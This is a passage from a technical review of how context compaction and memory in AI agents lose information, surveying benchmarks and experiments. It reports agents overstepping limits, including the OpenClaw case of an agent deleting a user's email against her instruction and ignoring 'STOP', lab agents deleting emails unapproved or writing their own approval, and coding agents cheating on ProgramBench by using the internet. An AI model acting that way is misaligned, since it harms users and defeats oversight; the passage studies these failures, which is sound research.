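The model got the third answer by dividing 40 runs by four time zones, which happened to work. For the last question, the search returned both the original deadline and a later note moving it to 14 April, and the model used the old one. The model answered half the questions correctly, but only a third of its answers were both correct and based on the stored fact:

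$$\underbrace{\tfrac{4}{6}}_{\text{written}} \times \underbrace{\tfrac{3}{4}}_{\text{retrieved}} \times \underbrace{\tfrac{2}{3}}_{\text{used}} = \tfrac{2}{6}.$$

Better search would fix only the question about the database. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) divides the chain into more steps, because a retrieved fact can also be badly placed in the prompt or lack the context the model needs to interpret it. Either way, the tester has to be able to read the memory. With latent memory or an encrypted summary, the tester can see only the answers.

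Probes also give the model a hint. The question about the database reveals that a database is off limits. An agent about to run a clean-up script gets no such reminder, so it might pass the probe and still delete the data. Some researchers therefore test whether agents obey an instruction as well as whether it stays in memory.

### Later questions and lucky answers

Testing only for what the memory was designed to keep will underestimate the loss. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model shorten a text for one known question and then asked it other questions about the same text. For a paragraph about Pushkin, the known question was whether he was a published and recognized author. The model kept the two sentences that answered it and could no longer answer what happened to him in 1820. Random deletion happened to keep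 the sentence about his transfer from the capital, so the model could answer the 1820 question.

Across 300 paragraphs cut to a quarter of their length, choosing sentences for the known question scored 11.4 points higher than random deletion on that question, but 0.4 points lower on later questions, a difference that could be chance. Summaries written for the known question also did no better than random deletion on later questions. One model's summaries scored 2.9 points lower, and another's scored about the same.

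However, the result depends on which questions are asked later. Using recordings of a customer-service agent, Yao and colleagues asked for order numbers and other identifiers that the agent went on to use. On these questions, the same selection method beat random deletion by 22.3 points.

Models can also score well with no memory. On four-choice questions about long conversations, a model with an empty memory scored 81.4%. A memory system that scored 85% on this test would have closed only about a fifth of the gap between that score and 100%. With more plausible wrong options, the model with an empty memory still scored 60.2%.

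In another test, Yao and colleagues had a model judge whether a document supported a claim. The model was right 25.2 points more often with selected sentences than with randomly kept ones. But the advantage disappeared when they counted a verdict as right only if the remaining text supported it. The model may have known some of the facts from its training, or guessed from related sentences.

### Checking what a system stores and updates

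In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) inspect the stored entries directly. They generated conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, and a list of 14,948 facts that a memory system should store. After each session, GPT-4o compares the system's entries with the list. It also checks whether the system replaces old facts, such as when a user's health worsens from "good" to "poor". In some conversations, the assistant says something false about the user, who neither confirms nor denies it. The system should not store these false statements.

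The table gives percentages for the shorter of two versions, with about 160,000 tokens per user.

| System | Listed facts stored | Stored entries accurate | Unconfirmed claims ignored | Updates correct | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 53.0 |
| Mem0ᵍ | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 54.7 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 35.3 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 67.2 |
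| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 54.1 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 | 55.5 |

Testing only question answering would have missed much of this. Supermemory answered slightly more questions correctly than Mem0 but got fewer updates right. Almost all the failed updates were omissions, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of them to the extraction step, since a system can't update a fact it never stored.

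The columns are misleading if read separately, because a system that stored nothing would score 100% for ignoring unconfirmed claims. Memobase scored highest on that measure, but it stored little. In the longer version, which adds irrelevant dialogue until each user's history reaches a million tokens, Mem0 ignored 87.7% of unconfirmed claims but stored only 3.2% of the listed facts.

HaluMem doesn't test retrieval separately, so when the right entry is stored but the answer is wrong, either the search or the model could have caused the error. It also can't measure extraction unless testers can list what a system stored in each session, which is why Zep's row has gaps. Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, the system that came first on most measures. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

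### Masked reconstruction

The two methods described so far need someone to write questions or list facts. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing whether a summary helps a model rebuild the original text. It splits an agent's old history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A model then tries to write out the hidden blocks using the summary and the visible blocks.

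A second model compares each attempt with the original. Recall $r_i$ is the share of hidden block $i$ that the attempt recovers, and precision $p_i$ is the share of the attempt that the original supports. The reward for a summary $S$ is the average over the hidden blocks $\Omega$, minus a penalty for length:

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}.$$

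Suppose a block contains ten facts and the attempt makes eight statements, six of them correct. Recall is 0.6 and precision is 0.75, which add up to 1.35. If the other blocks score the same and the summary uses half the permitted length $L_{\max}$, a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 subtracts 0.05, leaving a reward of 1.30. The reward includes precision because a model could otherwise raise its recall by inventing many plausible details.

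The reward stands in for mutual information. If $X$ is the hidden text and $V$ is everything still visible, the summary contributes

$$I(S;X \mid V) = H(X \mid V) - H(X \mid S,V)$$

bits, where $H$ is the uncertainty about the hidden text before and after reading the summary. If the only line that names the failing time zone is hidden and four zones are equally likely, a summary that names Kolkata contributes two bits. Zhang and colleagues don't calculate these amounts, and the reward can't be read as a number of bits. It can rank summaries of the same history, because the uncertainty before reading is the same for all of them.

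SumOne, a small model with 2 billion parameters that summarizes other agents' histories, was trained with the reward. The agent in the table was Qwen3.5-35B. DeepSearchQA tests web research and is scored from 0 to 1. Costs are per task.

| History given to the agent | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 ($0.170) | 63% ($0.286) | 77% |
| Agent's own summaries | 0.44 ($0.044) | 56% ($0.082) | – |
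| Same small model, untrained | 0.29 ($0.031) | 51% ($0.073) | 43% |
| Same small model, trained on a judge's rating of each summary | 0.41 | 54% | 36% |
| SumOne | 0.48 ($0.038) | 59% ($0.071) | 47% |

SumOne did better than the version trained on a judge's overall rating, which suggests that rebuilding the text from a summary is a better test of the summary than asking a model to rate it. The cost savings are probably overstated because the estimates leave out discounts for cached text, which would mostly benefit the agent with the full history.

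The last column shows a much larger loss than the other two. With SumOne's summaries, the agent solved nearly as many coding problems as with the full history, but its accuracy on questions about past chats fell by 30 points. Part of the drop may come from SumOne's training, which used only web searches and coding. Even so, an agent can often finish a task without details it would need to answer a direct question.

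Reconstruction also weights all text equally, so a summarizer loses little reward by dropping an eight-word instruction from a block that is otherwise tool output. If a visible block repeats the name of the time zone, the summary earns no reward for including it, even though compaction will later remove that block too. Random masking reduces this problem, since about a quarter of masks would hide both copies.

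### Recovering what the agent learned about a user

*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's memory reveals about users whose traits and history the researchers chose in advance. They generated 50 users, each with 31 hidden facts about their skills, knowledge, past events, views of themselves and preferences about how an assistant should help. One user, for example, has a driver's practical sense of the local roads.

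For each fact, a model wrote an ordinary request that might bring it out, such as help deciding the order of several stops. Another model read only the request and rejected it if it gave the fact away. A simulated user then worked through all 31 requests with the agent, which kept its memory between requests.

Afterwards, a model used the memory to write a short description of each hidden fact, and a separate judge graded each description from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues averaged the grades into a recovery score, giving each of the five categories equal weight. They calculated this score once with the whole store and once with only the five entries that the system's own search returned. If the model recovers a fact from the whole store but not from the five entries, the system stored the fact but its search did not retrieve it.

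| Memory | Tasks completed | Recovery, whole store | Recovery, five entries | Approximate size in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | – | 0 |
| Verbatim turns | 99.9% | 0.624 | 0.503 | 106,000 |
| Linked notes (A-MEM) | 99.9% | 0.611 | 0.540 | 47,000 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 99.9% | 0.613 | 0.473 | 42,000 |
| Trained memory manager (Mem-T) | 99.9% | 0.130 | 0.465 | 478,000 |

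Task completion did not measure memory, since an agent without any did just as well. The requests were easy and took two or three turns on average. Mem-T's score for the whole store was low because its entries were too long for the reading model's context window.

The system that stored verbatim turns scored only 0.624, even though the reading model received every turn. Since nothing was lost in writing, the shortfall must be due to facts that the user never revealed clearly, inferences that the reading model didn't make, or strict grading. Compared with 0.624, the linked notes and extracted facts lost almost nothing, although they took up less than half the space.

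Search made a bigger difference, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Five verbatim turns contain about 3,400 characters, while five of Mem0's facts contain about 1,000. Every search also used a general question, such as "What best describes the user's geographic_knowledge?" For the driver, A-MEM's search returned remarks about the wording of customer messages, although its notes contained his routes. An agent planning a delivery would probably have searched for street or town names and might have found the routes.

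Past events were the hardest to recover. Excluding Mem-T's whole-store results, they scored between 0.42 and 0.45 with the whole store and between 0.23 and 0.35 with five entries, while preferences about help scored at least 0.72 in both conditions. Ma and colleagues suggest that systems record an event without recording what it meant to the user.

Some of these targets may have been unreasonably hard. The hidden fact about one student was that she had realized asking questions helps more than pretending to understand. While working on a school worksheet, she told the agent that she liked the phrase "I don't have to know it yet. I just have to find it." Ma and colleagues consider this an implicit disclosure, but the phrase doesn't mention asking questions.

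### Where MemAudit places the blame

For each fact that scored below 0.75, a model looked for the cause. It first judged whether the request could have brought the fact out, then whether the conversation had revealed it. If not, the model decided whether the agent had ignored the topic or the user had said too little. The results for verbatim turns were:

| Outcome | Whole store | Five entries |
|---|---|---|
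| Recovered | 982 | 682 |
| Revealed but not recovered | 481 | 666 |
| Request could not bring it out | 43 | 56 |
| Agent never raised the topic | 41 | 107 |
| User said too little | 3 | 39 |

In the whole-store column, the memory contained every word of the conversations, so the 481 failures in the second row happened when the model interpreted the text or the judge graded the result. Ma and colleagues still call that row memory failures.

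The last two rows differ between columns because the model checks only the conversation meant to reveal the fact. With the whole store, the reading model could also pick up hints from other conversations, and when the search didn't return those hints, the loss was attributed to the agent or the user. The users can't have become less talkative, because the conversations were identical in both columns.

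Ma and colleagues also tested whether recovery predicts useful behaviour. They gave a model five retrieved memories and asked it questions that depended on the user's personality. On the three measures most closely related to memory, answers averaged 3.39 out of 5 without memory and between 3.72 and 3.77 with it. The three systems ranked in the same order as they did on recovery from five entries, but their scores were too close for the order to mean much.

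### Model judges and invented users

HaluMem, SumOne and MemAudit all rely on language models as judges. Checking a judge against people takes more than counting how often they agree, because two graders who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In Jarmak's example, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5, and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would produce 82%, so kappa is only 0.44.

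In MemAudit, people and the model agreed in 71 of 86 cases (82.6%) about whether a conversation had revealed the fact. Expected chance agreement was 54.9%, which gives a kappa of 0.61. This agreement is decent, but a weak basis for conclusions about individual cases. When people chose among all the possible causes of failure, they agreed with the model in 75% of 120 cases.

The published human check covered these labels and the users' satisfaction, but not the recovery scores. For those, Ma and colleagues compared the judge with four other models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored verbatim turns at 0.582 and GPT-5.5 scored them at 0.636, a difference about four times the gap between the best and worst of the three comparable systems. The judges agreed on which system was best in each condition, but models can share mistakes, so their agreement can't replace checking the scores against people's grades.

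Wording can also change a score. One user wanted the assistant to correct mistakes firmly. The judge gave 0 to a description that said she had "high pushback tolerance" and 0.75 to one that said "low pushback tolerance", because either phrase can describe someone who welcomes correction.

In a larger human check, eight annotators reviewed 700 HaluMem sessions and rated 95.7% of them correct. This is evidence that the conversations and reference answers are good, but not that GPT-4o's grading is accurate.

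The simulated users are another weakness. MemAudit instructs its simulator to volunteer relevant past events and gives its users only facts they have a clear view on, so Ma and colleagues treat their absolute scores as upper bounds. All the users are based in the United States. Real people may be vaguer or more private, and some of what they want remembered won't fit any of the five categories.

### Running the same task with and without the loss

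An agent that fails after compaction might have failed anyway, so *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) keeps the task, model, instructions and tools the same and changes only the context. In one condition, a program deletes old turns. In another, it replaces them with a summary that fits the same token limit. A further condition restores the missing facts in a message at the end of the prompt.

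The experiment checks whether agents run extra searches for information they have lost. If those searches stop when the lost facts are restored, the loss caused them. A task score would not reflect the extra searches if the agent eventually found what it needed.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with its full history and again with a summary.

| | Succeeds with summary | Fails with summary |
|---|---|---|
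| Succeeds with full history | 50 | 12 |
| Fails with full history | 8 | 30 |

The agent fails 42 tasks with the summary, but it also fails 30 of those with the full history. Compaction may explain the other 12, although the agent fails 8 different tasks only with the full history. The net loss is 4 points, with a standard error of about 4.5, so it could easily be chance. Jarmak points out that comparing outcomes item by item reduces the uncertainty, and ignoring the pairing here would raise the standard error to about 6.9. Repeating each task several times would show which of the 12 failures happen consistently.

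Restoring a fact in a message at the end of the prompt also draws the agent's attention to it. The agent might have overlooked the same fact in its full history. Testers can check this by adding the same message to the full history.

As another control, Yao and colleagues restored either some of the missing evidence or the same number of irrelevant sentences when a model's answer had become wrong after deletion. The share of answers corrected was 26.8 percentage points higher with the evidence, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

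Paired runs come closest to showing that lost information caused harm, but they detect only harm that occurs during the test. For example, an agent can lose the instruction not to touch the billing database and still pass every task that doesn't involve a database.

### A more convincing test

A better test would start with logs of real work from people who had agreed to share them. Testers would compact each log partway through and base their questions on what the agent needed afterwards, as Yao and colleagues did with order numbers. Testers would then have to guess much less about which information matters. Some important needs are rare, so testers would also add instructions that matter only once, late in the task.

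Agents would continue from the same point with either the full record, the compacted memory, the compacted memory plus the missing facts, or a randomly shortened record of the same length. If the results split as in the example above, a test would need about 480 tasks to distinguish a 4-point loss from chance. People who didn't know which memory the agent had used would grade the recovery scores and the causes of failure in a sample of the results.

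The hardest part would be continuing a real task from the middle. Testers can restore a code repository to its earlier state, but they can't ask the original user to react to something the agent didn't do the first time. When a task depends on the user's reactions, they would need either a simulated user, with the weaknesses described above, or volunteers who do new work with agents while the testers vary the agents' memory.

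## What summaries drop and whether the work suffers

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, wrote on X that an AI agent was deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. In the post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during it.

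Yue's screenshot shows the agent issuing one command after another to clear out old messages. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked what it was doing, told it not to, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". It continued until she ran to the computer. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Yue had tried the agent on the test inbox for weeks, and that she called the episode a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reported that speakers at a large technology fair in Barcelona were debating the episode on the main stage by the following week.

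The case is weaker evidence about compaction than its fame suggests. It relies on Yue's own diagnosis that compaction caused the deletions. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored the new messages she sent while it was working. Perhaps the program didn't pass them to the model in time. The extent of the damage is also unclear. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails.

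### The same situation in an experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They use the term "side constraint" for a user's standing instruction, like Yue's, about how a task may be done. Without it, the agent has the same goal but is free to do things the user would object to.

The agent in this experiment ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had a mailbox of 460 emails and tools for listing, reading and deleting them. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. That instruction was the only safeguard against the agent using the delete tool. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, a program compacted it with the prompt that OpenClaw uses. The user then told the agent to continue, in one of five phrasings such as "Keep going", but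 never approved a deletion.

| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The 100 sessions come from 20 runs, each continued five times from the same summary with a different phrase each time. The zero in the first row is therefore based on 20 runs. An agent that broke the rule in 14% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a violation.

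The link between losing the instruction and deleting emails is clearer. The instruction survived in the summaries behind 25 of the sessions, and agents deleted emails in 2 of those (8%). They deleted emails in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Even with the instruction restated, one agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and went on to delete eight emails.

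The experiment did not include agents that continued from the same point with their full history, so some of the deletions may have happened because the agent was further along and had a list of suggestions ready to act on. But restating the instruction more than halved the number of sessions with deletions, so the missing instruction must account for a large part of them.

### ConPact

Wang and colleagues built a set of tests called ConPact to measure how often summaries keep such instructions. They wrote 15 side constraints of five kinds. Some restrict what the agent may do (not sending an email without showing the draft) or what information it may reveal. Others specify how it works (searching the web before answering), which of several good options it picks (using metric units), or how it formats a reply.

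They used 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens each in each of three scenarios (chats, tool use and research). They added the constraints one at a time to the first user message of each history, which gave 750 cases per scenario. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the text still stated the constraint. A person who checked 50 of these cases without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts reached the same verdict on all 50. The table shows retention, the percentage of constraints that survived.

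| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less important tokens) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
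| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The study's headline result, 17%, is the average of all 24 figures and depends heavily on the choice of methods. The first six rows average 6%, and two of those methods had almost no chance of keeping a sentence from the start of a long history. GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, even though it worked on histories of 220,000 tokens, but it was tested on fewer cases because of the expense. The 17% therefore doesn't measure how often a current commercial agent remembers its instructions.

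Chats were hardest for most methods, probably because of how the researchers built them. Each history joins about 128 separate conversations, so roughly 250 messages on other subjects follow the constraint. Few people use one chat window like that. But every constraint in these tests began with "For the rest of this session", so the wording gave a summarizer no reason to drop it as expired.

Lack of space is also a poor explanation for the omitted constraints. The open-weight models wrote summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens, and most of the constraints are a single short sentence. The same was true of Zahn and Chana's constraint test.

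### Length, position and wording

Retention was much higher for short histories. In the tool-use scenario, it reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. The summaries stayed almost the same length. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 533 tokens on average for a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 for one of 100,000, which left far less room for each sentence of the longer history. An agent could compact earlier to retain more each time, but it would then have to compact more often. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so they can't say whether compacting earlier would retain more overall.

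Retention also depended on where the constraint appeared. For the same model and prompt, it was 36% when the constraint was in the first user message, 57% in the middle one and 80% in the last. The researchers think a constraint is more likely to be kept when it is close to the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history. Consistent with this, halving the history raised retention to 59% for constraints in the first message and left it almost unchanged for those in the last. The instructions most at risk are therefore those that users give at the start, as Yue did.

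Users can make an instruction slightly more likely to be retained by rewording or repeating it. Without "For the rest of this session" or any other added phrase, retention was 24%. Calling the instruction an important constraint raised it to 38%, and using both phrases did no better. Repetition helped for about the first ten times, with no further gain after thirty. Few users would tell an agent that many times not to send an email without their approval.

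The constraints in these histories are artificial, so Wang and colleagues also collected 126 that people had written in bug reports and feature requests on GitHub. They paired each with the log of a coding agent that had worked on the request. No method retained more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns retained a surprisingly high 17.5%, because some agents had repeated the constraint as they worked. This test didn't include GPT-5.4-mini, which did best in the other tests.

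### Effective retention

An agent may ignore a constraint that the summary states, or happen to comply with one that it omits. ConPact therefore also measures compliance, using questions with two possible answers. After "Email Sarah and let her know I'll be late", for instance, the model has to choose between showing the draft and sending it. Since a model that has never seen the constraint often picks the right answer, Wang and colleagues correct for this:

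$$ER = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{comp}} - \bar{c}_{\text{full}}}{\bar{c}_{\text{ub}} - \bar{c}_{\text{full}}}.$$

Here $\bar{c}_{\text{comp}}$ is the compliance rate after compaction. The baseline $\bar{c}_{\text{full}}$ is the rate with the full history but without the constraint, and $\bar{c}_{\text{ub}}$ is the rate when the constraint comes right after the summary. The result is called effective retention.

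Suppose a model complies 50% of the time without the constraint, 58% after compaction and 90% with the reminder. Then

$$ER = \frac{0.58 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = \frac{0.08}{0.40} = 0.20.$$

A compliance rate of 58% may sound tolerable, but the summary has provided only a fifth of the benefit of a reminder.

In the tool-use scenario, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt had an effective retention of 28%, the highest of the open-weight models. With the full history and the constraint in its original place, the model complied 65.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% without the constraint and 98.4% with the reminder directly before the question. By the same formula, the full history would score only 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% comes from comparing an instruction 100,000 tokens back with the reminder, rather than from compaction. Two smaller models complied more often after compaction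 than with the full history. One of them, Qwen3-30B, went from 45.7% to 59.8%.

Compaction did far more harm when gpt-oss-120b could write freely and call tools than when it chose between two answers. On the six constraints that suited the free-form test, compliance was 73.4% with the full history and 31.8% after compaction, not much better than the 27.8% without any constraint. This test is closer to how people use agents, so it deserves more weight than the two-choice questions, although it covers only six constraints.

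The GitHub constraints show the opposite problem, where judging by retention alone can make a summary look more harmful than it is. LLMLingua-2 kept fewer than 1% of them, yet the model still chose the compliant answer 80.2% of the time. Many of these constraints may ask for what a sensible programmer would do anyway, or the rest of the history may have given enough hints.

### Benchmark scores after compaction

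Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested whether agents do worse at their tasks when summaries lose so much, using stronger models and tasks lasting hours. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview inside the coding agent OpenCode. Gemini rarely filled enough of its context to need compaction, so its results provide little evidence.

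The agents worked on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, they reimplement the experiments of a published machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, they rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but whose code they cannot read. In PostTrainBench, they have ten hours and one GPU to improve a small language model.

The researchers first varied the point at which compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, however, scored 0.38 on PaperBench when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later, though its ProgramBench scores were flat.

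They then compared five methods, all starting at 160,000 tokens. In the default method, the agent summarizes its own work. The others remove old tool outputs before summarizing, save the full history to a file, delete the model's earlier reasoning, or have a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary. None reliably beat the default on any benchmark. On PaperBench, some were much worse for some models:

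| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own summary | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Old tool outputs removed | similar | similar | similar |
| History saved to a file | similar | similar | 0.24 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | similar | 0.43 | similar |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | similar | 0.43 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.4 can compact its context 15 times without trouble when it writes its own summaries, but loses 16 points when a weaker model writes them. Claude Opus 4.6 lost nothing measurable under any method. Salle and colleagues suggest that Haiku's summaries might have suited Opus better because both models come from the same company. A developer who tests a method on one model can't assume that it will work with another.

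These comparisons are too rough to rule out a loss of a few points. Each figure in the table comes from three papers with two runs each, and the scores exclude runs that produced no valid submission. On PostTrainBench, the results varied too much to judge the effect of earlier compaction.

### Rules that vanish while scores hold

The ProgramBench instructions include three rules against cheating: the agent may not copy the original program, may not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. The rules appear only in the first message. Claude Sonnet 5 checked whether each summary repeated them, and its labels agreed well with those of a person who independently labelled 110 summaries.

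After the first compaction, the summaries were missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules. That rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. The models dropped these rules even though OpenCode's prompt includes a direct request for constraints "that should persist". Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules across all its compactions, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

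Salle and colleagues attribute the rise over time to each summary building on the last, as in Du's summarization drift. This is surely part of the explanation, but Opus also compacted far less often than the other two models, so the later averages come mostly from the models that lose the most. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a more sudden loss, which it calls context collapse. A model that has to rewrite all its accumulated notes at once may replace them with a much shorter text that leaves out most of the detail.

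According to the study's main text, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules in compaction can't explain when the cheating started. The appendix shows that this is true mainly of Claude Opus 4.6. The table counts the runs in which an agent broke a rule, grouped by when it first did so.

| First violation | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
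| Before any compaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| After a summary that kept the rule | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After a summary that lacked the rule | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the two OpenAI models, most violations came after a summary that had dropped the rule. But their summaries usually lacked the rules, so this would probably be true even if violations happened at random.

A fairer comparison is how often agents broke rules that the latest summary stated and rules that it omitted, before the next compaction. In runs that had not cheated before their first compaction, agents broke 23 of 3,940 omitted rules (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 stated rules (0.3%). All 26 violations involved the internet. The rate was twice as high for omitted rules, but a difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The study therefore doesn't show whether losing a rule led to cheating, because violations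 were too rare to reveal even a doubling of the risk.

An ordinary score wouldn't show the problem in any case. When Salle and colleagues gave a zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell as the number of compactions rose, and runs with 32 or more scored 0.28 below the task average. Without this penalty, scores stayed flat. Runs with many compactions are also longer and give agents more opportunities to cheat, so the decline isn't evidence that compaction caused the rule-breaking.

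### What people ask for and how they want it done

Benchmarks give the agent one instruction at the start and none after that. Salle and colleagues studied what happens when people keep giving directions, using 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, each with at least one compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and checked whether an agent could recover them from the next summary.

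| Kind of constraint | Example | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under this condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |
| All kinds, including others | | 19% |

With a stricter second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the overall loss was 24.5%, but the same contrast appeared between features and the other two kinds.

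These summaries did much better than those in ConPact. They kept about 64% of process instructions and scope exclusions, while no method in the GitHub test kept more than 28.6% of constraints. Claude Code produced the SWE-chat sessions, probably with stronger models than the open-weight ones that Wang and colleagues used. People may also have stated many of their constraints shortly before compaction, whereas a GitHub request comes at the beginning. The scoring standards also differ, since a constraint in SWE-chat counted as kept if the summary clearly implied it.

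Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether the information also exists outside the conversation. An agent can read the code to find a feature it has already built, and its plans and test results are often on disk too, but a user's instruction about what to leave alone usually exists only in the conversation. The researchers also suspect that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include what it must avoid.

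This explanation accounts for the steady benchmark scores and for the flat ProgramBench results of GPT-5.3-Codex, whose work was almost entirely in files. It also fits the inbox experiment, where the agent could still list the emails after compaction but the user's instruction was gone. The researchers didn't test the explanation directly, but they could by writing the rules into a project file for half of the runs and comparing how often agents broke them with and without the file.

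It is also uncertain whether the losses hurt users in SWE-chat. About half of the missing constraints never became relevant again. Of those that did, agents violated 7 of 24 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) of the constraints that the summary kept. The gap was widest for process instructions, at 4 of 7 against 3 of 19. The overall difference is in the same direction as in ProgramBench, but the numbers are again too small to rule out chance. A user who has said which files to leave alone may still care more about a single violation than about the average.

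### Asking for better summaries

The simplest remedy is to instruct the summarizer to keep constraints. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt asking for every constraint that should govern later responses. In the chat scenario, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. These gains are large, but the summaries still dropped most of the constraints.

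OpenClaw's prompt goes further and reserves a section of the summary for constraints and preferences. With this prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's retention was 98% in the research scenario but 6.7% in chats. In the inbox experiment, three quarters of the summaries written with this prompt omitted the instruction to wait. Even with a reserved section, the model still has to find the constraint and decide that it applies.

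Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that only Gemini CLI, Google's agent, checks its own summaries. After writing a summary, the model gets another turn to look for critical information it left out, which adds one call per compaction. Rombaut describes the mechanism but doesn't measure its effect. The check should help with accidental omissions, such as a file name. It may help less with side constraints if the model left them out because it thought they were unimportant, since the same model decides what counts as critical. Running ConPact with and without the extra turn would show whether this is so.

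### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues had more success when they stored constraints separately instead of relying on the summarizer to keep them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each new user message along with the assistant's previous reply. It checks whether the message contains an instruction that would still apply if the user raised an unrelated subject several turns later. If so, it adds a one-sentence version of the instruction to a list, with a short quotation as evidence. The program keeps this list out of the history during compaction and appends it to each new summary.

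| Scenario | Retention in summaries | Retention in list | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chats | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The extra work is small because the model reads only what the user wrote, and it took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens. The list is effectively a simple form of structured memory, with one record for each instruction. The result is more convincing than Zahn and Chana's because a model had to recognize the constraints in conversation, which their test did not require.

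The test conditions were favourable, however. Each constraint included an explicit statement that it applied for the rest of the session, which is almost exactly what the small model is meant to detect. A less explicit constraint, such as "Careful with the billing database, it's live", would be harder to recognize. Some of the improvement in compliance is also due to the list's position at the end of the prompt, where the model is most likely to follow it.

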